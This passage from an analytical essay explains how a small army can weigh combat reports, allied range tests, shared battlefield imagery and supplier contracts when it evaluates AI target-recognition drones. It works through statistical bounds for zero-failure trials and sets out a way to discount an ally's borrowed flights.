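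Combat is much worse for estimating a success rate, because lost drones often return no data. Suppose crews launch 100 drones, 40 of them into heavy jamming. The drones hit 90 per cent of their targets without jamming and 30 per cent with it, so 66 of the 100 hit. The jamming also cuts the video, so recordings come back from all 60 unjammed flights but only ten of the jammed ones. An analyst who counts the recordings would find 57 hits in 70 flights, or 81 per cent.

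The army can protect itself from this error if it knows how many drones the crews launched. In the example, 57 flights were known hits, 13 were known misses and 30 were unknown, so the true success rate must lie between 57 and 87 per cent. The supplier can narrow this wide range only by finding out what happened to the missing drones.

Many published figures omit the number of launches. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. If crews also launched ten times as many AI-guided drones, accuracy has not changed. The points system could add to the problem, since it gives crews much more reason to document hits than misses.

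Crews also choose their targets, which affects how often their drones succeed. Suppose two identical drones hit 90 per cent of vehicles in the open and 50 per cent of those under trees. One brigade flies the first drone against vehicles in the open on 80 flights out of 100, and reports 82 per cent success. Another flies the second drone against vehicles under trees on 80 flights out of 100, and reports 58 per cent. A buyer comparing their reviews would prefer the first drone, even though the two are identical. If the drones differed, the same mistake could lead the buyer to choose the worse one. The mix of targets can also change for reasons unrelated to the drone, because Ukraine's General Staff meets Brave1 every week to adjust how many points units earn.

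Combat evidence can also go out of date when the enemy adapts. Columbia SIPA describes an example from Pokrovsk, a city that Russia began trying to capture in 2024. Many Ukrainian jammers there worked mainly against radio signals at around 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz. Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, noticed this and moved its drones to frequencies around 3 gigahertz, which made most of the jammers useless. New jammers that covered more frequencies arrived within a month of a request on Brave1, but a favourable report on the old ones would have been out of date within weeks. Products change as well. If a supplier updates its drone every two weeks, a six-month combat record covers 13 versions.

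Sales pressure makes "combat-proven" an even weaker claim. In Rozouvan's *Ukrainian partnerships grow as strategic advantage for Europe*, an official from a British defence industry association predicts that customers will ask companies whether Ukraine uses their technology and, if not, why not. A company can answer yes after only ten flights. *NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine* reports that General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, said the few companies that had tried their weapons in Ukraine either learned a lot or went home because they could not compete. Companies that went home are unlikely to mention it in their marketing.

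A small army should therefore use combat reports mainly to find out what goes wrong. If one crew reports that a recogniser marked burnt-out tanks as live ones, that is reason enough for a test flight, even if nobody knows how often the error happened.

### Is it right to test weapons in someone else's war?

The U.S. Commerce Department's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide*, written for exporters, calls Ukraine "a rare chance to field-test weapons". Many people will find that phrase distasteful. If a recogniser mistakes a bus for a target on a test range, testers record the error, but at the front the same mistake may kill passengers who never agreed to take part in a trial. Conscripts cannot easily refuse to use a prototype either. Meanwhile, the foreign company gains the knowledge and the sales.

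Ukraine answers that it did not choose the war. Its soldiers will fight tomorrow with whatever they have, and an imperfect drone may be better than none. Ukraine's own government invites the companies to show what they can offer. Outsiders who object on Ukrainians' behalf should at least explain what the soldiers ought to use instead.

This is a good argument for trying a weapon that will probably help the unit that receives it. It does not justify a company skipping range tests it could have afforded, because then the crew takes a risk only to save the company money. Nor does it justify a country at peace leaving Ukrainians to find the faults before it places an order. Such a country can ask a supplier for range results from before the first combat flight, and refuse to count combat flights as evidence if the supplier has no such results.

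The buyer also cannot substitute Ukraine's legal checks for its own. Products that Brave1 funds or sells reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public (Goussac and Boulanin, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A state with its own duty to review new weapons would need to know at least which version the reviewers examined and for what use.

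### Borrowing an ally's range and pictures

An ally's tests are usually better controlled than combat, and an army may be able to rent the ally's range as well as read its results. NATO's best-known network of test centres belongs to its Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, or DIANA. In March 2024 the network had 182 centres in 28 countries, many of them existing laboratories, universities and ranges. DIANA mainly helps young companies develop products with both civilian and military uses, so its usual customer is a company, and an army that wants the test results will probably have to ask that company for them.

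NATO support does not replace a military's own tests either. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target but relied on a map drawn by a person. A buyer would need to know who will draw that map for its own sector and what happens if the map is wrong.

Armies can also rent ranges. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists 11 countries that had bilateral test agreements with the United States at the time. These agreements let countries use each other's facilities and pay for each use, without building or funding a range together. Estonia was not on the list. The European Defence Agency, an EU body, also had a database of the more than 100 test facilities across Europe. A southern army could use such arrangements to rent a snowy range for a week and offer a week at a desert range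 in return.

The American agreements also allow the Pentagon to send its own staff to work at foreign facilities. For a small army, sending an observer may be the cheapest option of all, at perhaps a few thousand euros. An officer who watches the ally's 200 flights can write down how the vehicles were parked, who flew the drone and whether anyone repeated a failed flight. The army would learn far more from those notes than from the summary report.

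Planning the tests together is better still. If four armies each fly thirty flights to the same plan, with the same version of the system, and none of the 120 flights fails, the upper bound on the overall failure rate falls from 9.5 per cent to 2.5. Each army still has only thirty flights in its own conditions. But a recogniser that works against the different backgrounds of four countries is less likely to depend on a shortcut, such as the mud on one range.

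Battlefield images are easier to share than test ranges, and Ukraine probably has more of them than anyone else in Europe. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs in September 2026. The platform has more than 5 million labelled battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Up to a dozen British companies will be able to use the frames inside a secure system but not download them. Britain is considering using the data for its own target identification, according to Janes (2026).

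Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says more than 100 Ukrainian companies already use a similar service, the Brave1 Dataroom (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). A small army with access to either service could ask Ukraine to set aside 2,000 test frames that no company has trained on.

Ukraine also removes identifying details from the Avengers data and delays its release to protect its troops. If the delay is 12 weeks and new camouflage appears every six weeks on average, the newest available frames have only about a 14 per cent chance of showing everything the enemy is using now. The delay is reasonable, but the army still needs photographs of the latest camouflage.

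### Why one country's pass is not another's

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to using an ally's results. An ally may share a drone's success rate but not which jammers it faced, because an enemy could use that information to decide which jammers to build. The buyer then doesn't know the conditions under which the drone succeeded.

Militaries also have different rules for using a system, which affect how many errors they can accept. An ally that always confirms a target with a second sensor might accept a recogniser that wrongly marks one bus in twenty as a target, while the small army has set its own limit at one in fifty. Both limits may be sensible, but a certificate marked only "passed" would not show which one the ally used.

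NATO members have agreed to accept one another's quality inspections in weapon factories. Inspectors in any country can check whether a part has the right dimensions. No comparable agreement seems to exist for tests of learned systems, and it would be much harder to write, because whether a system works well enough may depend on where the buyer intends to use it. Even the United States tests promising allied equipment itself. Its Foreign Comparative Testing programme had led to 280 purchases over about forty years, according to Stanley-Lockman.

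Experts from countries that trust each other much less have agreed on some general principles. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts drafted over nearly two years of unofficial talks. The practices include collecting test data in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use, and searching rigorously for hazards before moving a system to a new operational context. By that standard, the ally's desert flights would not be enough to clear the drone for a forest.

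The experts also suggest that governments share lessons, publish parts of their test methods and consider common standards for investigating serious incidents. They recommend caution when a new system's effects are unknown or disputed, until states have more experience. The practices are not binding, and the summary has no sample sizes or pass marks, which is probably partly why American and Chinese experts could agree on them. Still, shared incident reports would be useful even between rivals, since one army may learn what to look for from a failure in another's system.

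Closer allies could go further and test systems together. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary, proposes that Britain and Canada adopt shared standards and verification for AI and build joint test sites where both could try military systems under realistic constraints. Under the proposal, other allies in Europe and Asia could join later. The commentary argues that this would lower costs and reduce duplicated work while leaving room for national differences. It does not explain how far a pass in one country should count in another. For a drone, the partners could agree on a common score sheet and share the raw results, while each country sets its own pass mark. That would avoid most disputes about rules.

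### What to put in the contract

The supplier knows more about the drone than anyone else, but it also wants to sell it. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states need independent means of checking suppliers' claims, either through their own experts or through outside testers they trust. The contract decides what the supplier has to deliver and prove, so a small army should settle the following points before it signs:

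| What to demand | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Raw results of every flight, including aborted ones | A file that contains only the good days |
| A list of known failures and attempted repairs | Paying to discover the same faults again |
| The exact version and settings for each result | Results from a version no longer on sale |
| Notice of every change, and the right to retest before accepting it | Unannounced updates |
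| Access for independent testers whom the army chooses | Tests designed to be easy |
| Permission to share results with other buyers | Several armies paying for the same test |

The first demand matters most because a supplier can mislead a buyer by choosing which results to show. If a supplier runs twenty sets of thirty flights with a drone that misses one target in ten, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one set has no misses. The supplier can then submit only that set without saying anything false. Many autopilots number their log files, so an officer who asks for the logs can look for gaps in the numbers.

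For the right to retest to be useful, the contract should name the events that trigger a retest, such as a new model or camera, state who pays, and let the army keep using the old version until the new one has passed. If the planning assistant runs on the supplier's computers, the contract needs an extra clause, because the army cannot check the model's file there. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, warns that a foreign provider, under pressure from its own government, could quietly make a model slower or less accurate. She proposes that contracts require providers to disclose important changes and forbid them to cut off service during a conflict. An army can enforce the disclosure rule only if it can detect a change, so it should either run the assistant on its own computers or give it the same fifty test requests every morning.

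Quantum Systems, a drone maker, says that smaller firms commit large resources to military trials, and it wants Britain to spell out how a successful trial can lead to an order, according to Shephard's *UK drone suppliers call for clearer route from trials to contracts*. The complaint is legitimate, because an army that demands free tests may end up with only the largest companies as bidders. It could instead pay for the flights, or promise in writing to buy fifty drones if the first thirty flights succeed. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test methods. This would let a small company find out whether it can qualify before it spends money on a trial.

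### When the supplier refuses

India, a much larger buyer than Estonia, had to accept France's refusal to share the source code for important systems on the Rafale fighters it bought, including the radar and the mission computer. Gupta writes that India therefore needs French permission for any substantial modification, even to add its own weapons.

Testing a recogniser requires much less access than modifying a fighter. The army needs only a way to put pictures in and get boxes out, not the source code or the parameters. A supplier worried about its secrets can deliver the model on a locked computer, and the army can run its 2,000 photographs through it in a guarded room. If the raw results contain another customer's classified data, an independent tester with the right clearance could read them and report only the numbers of flights and misses in each condition. Britain has begun a pilot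 called the AI Model Arena, a common platform, developed with help from a British company, for testing models against the defence ministry's standards. Goussac and Boulanin say it could help make checks before fielding more rigorous.

If the supplier rejects these compromises too, the army should disregard the supplier's test claims. It would still have the results of its own thirty flights, and it could buy twenty drones for searching only, with a second source to confirm every target. It should hold back part of the payment until the drones pass. But if the supplier will not allow any independent test of how often the recogniser marks civilian vehicles, the army has no evidence for that half of its assurance case and should not use the drone to support attacks.

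### What 200 borrowed flights are worth

Suppose the ally shares everything, and its 200 desert flights really had no misses. One way to use them is to count each as a fraction w of one of the army's own flights. The zero-failure rule then gives a bound on the failure rate of:

1 − 0.05^(1/(30 + 200w))

At a weight of one tenth, the 200 flights count as 20. Adding them to thirty clean flights at home lowers the bound from 9.5 per cent to 5.8 per cent. At full weight, the same flights, with the same results, lower it to 1.3 per cent.

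The calculation is safe only if the desert flights deserve the weight. Suppose the desert was so easy that any drone would have found every vehicle there. Only the thirty home flights then test anything. A drone that misses 5.8 per cent of its targets at home would still complete those thirty flights without a miss 17 per cent of the time, so the army is running a 17 per cent risk of error where it had meant to accept 5. The risk rises quickly with the weight:

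| Weight of each allied flight | Flights added | Bound on the failure rate | Risk of error if the desert flights are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 1/20 | 10 | 7.2% | 11% |
| 1/10 | 20 | 5.8% | 17% |
| 1/4 | 50 | 3.7% | 33% |
| 1/2 | 100 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.3% | 68% |

No formula gives the right weight for the desert flights. An officer might halve it three times, once each for desert instead of forest, no jamming, and expert crews instead of conscripts. That gives a weight of one eighth and a bound of 5.3 per cent. A more cautious colleague might divide by three each time, which gives one twenty-seventh and a bound of 7.7 per cent. They can't tell from the desert flights who is right. They should agree on the weight before the home flights begin, and write down their reasons.

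The weight should apply only to successes. If the ally's drone missed a tank in the shade of a rock, the army should recreate the miss at home rather than count it as a tenth of a miss. The miss would prove that the fault exists, and shade is more common in a forest than in a desert.

With borrowed flights weighted at one tenth, an army that made no flights of its own would have the equivalent of 20 flights and a bound of 13.9 per cent. If the desert results then turned out to be irrelevant, it would have no evidence at all. Borrowed results can add to an army's own tests, but an army that relies on them alone has no protection against a difference that nobody thought of.

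### Fifteen flights that check the weight

The army should first confirm that it has the same version of the system as its ally, which requires no flights. It can then use half of its thirty flights to check whether the ally's results carry over.

Five flights should copy the ally's trials as closely as possible, over open ground in good light. Five successes would prove little, so the army should compare the distance at which the recogniser first marks each vehicle. If it typically marked vehicles at 400 metres in the ally's trials but does so at 250 metres in the army's, something important differs, perhaps the camera settings or the way the crews fly.

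Ten more flights should go to conditions the ally never met, such as wet forest with jamming. The ally's clean record rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above 1.5 per cent in the desert. If the drone were equally good in the forest, the chance of at least one miss in ten flights would be at most 14 per cent. If it missed one vehicle in five there, the chance would be 89 per cent. A sensible rule, fixed in advance, is to give the ally's record no weight after any miss in these ten flights until engineers have found the cause. With one miss and no weight on the ally's record, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 14.9 per cent.

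The army should spread the remaining 15 flights at random across the conditions it expects, to look for differences missing from the list.

These checks can show that a weight was too high, but they cannot confirm that it was right. To confirm the 1.3 per cent bound itself, the army would need 230 flights without a failure, and it borrowed the ally's results because it could not fly that many. If all thirty of its own flights succeed, the commander should therefore see both bounds, 9.5 per cent from the army's flights alone and 5.8 per cent with the ally's included, along with the weight and the name of the officer who chose it.
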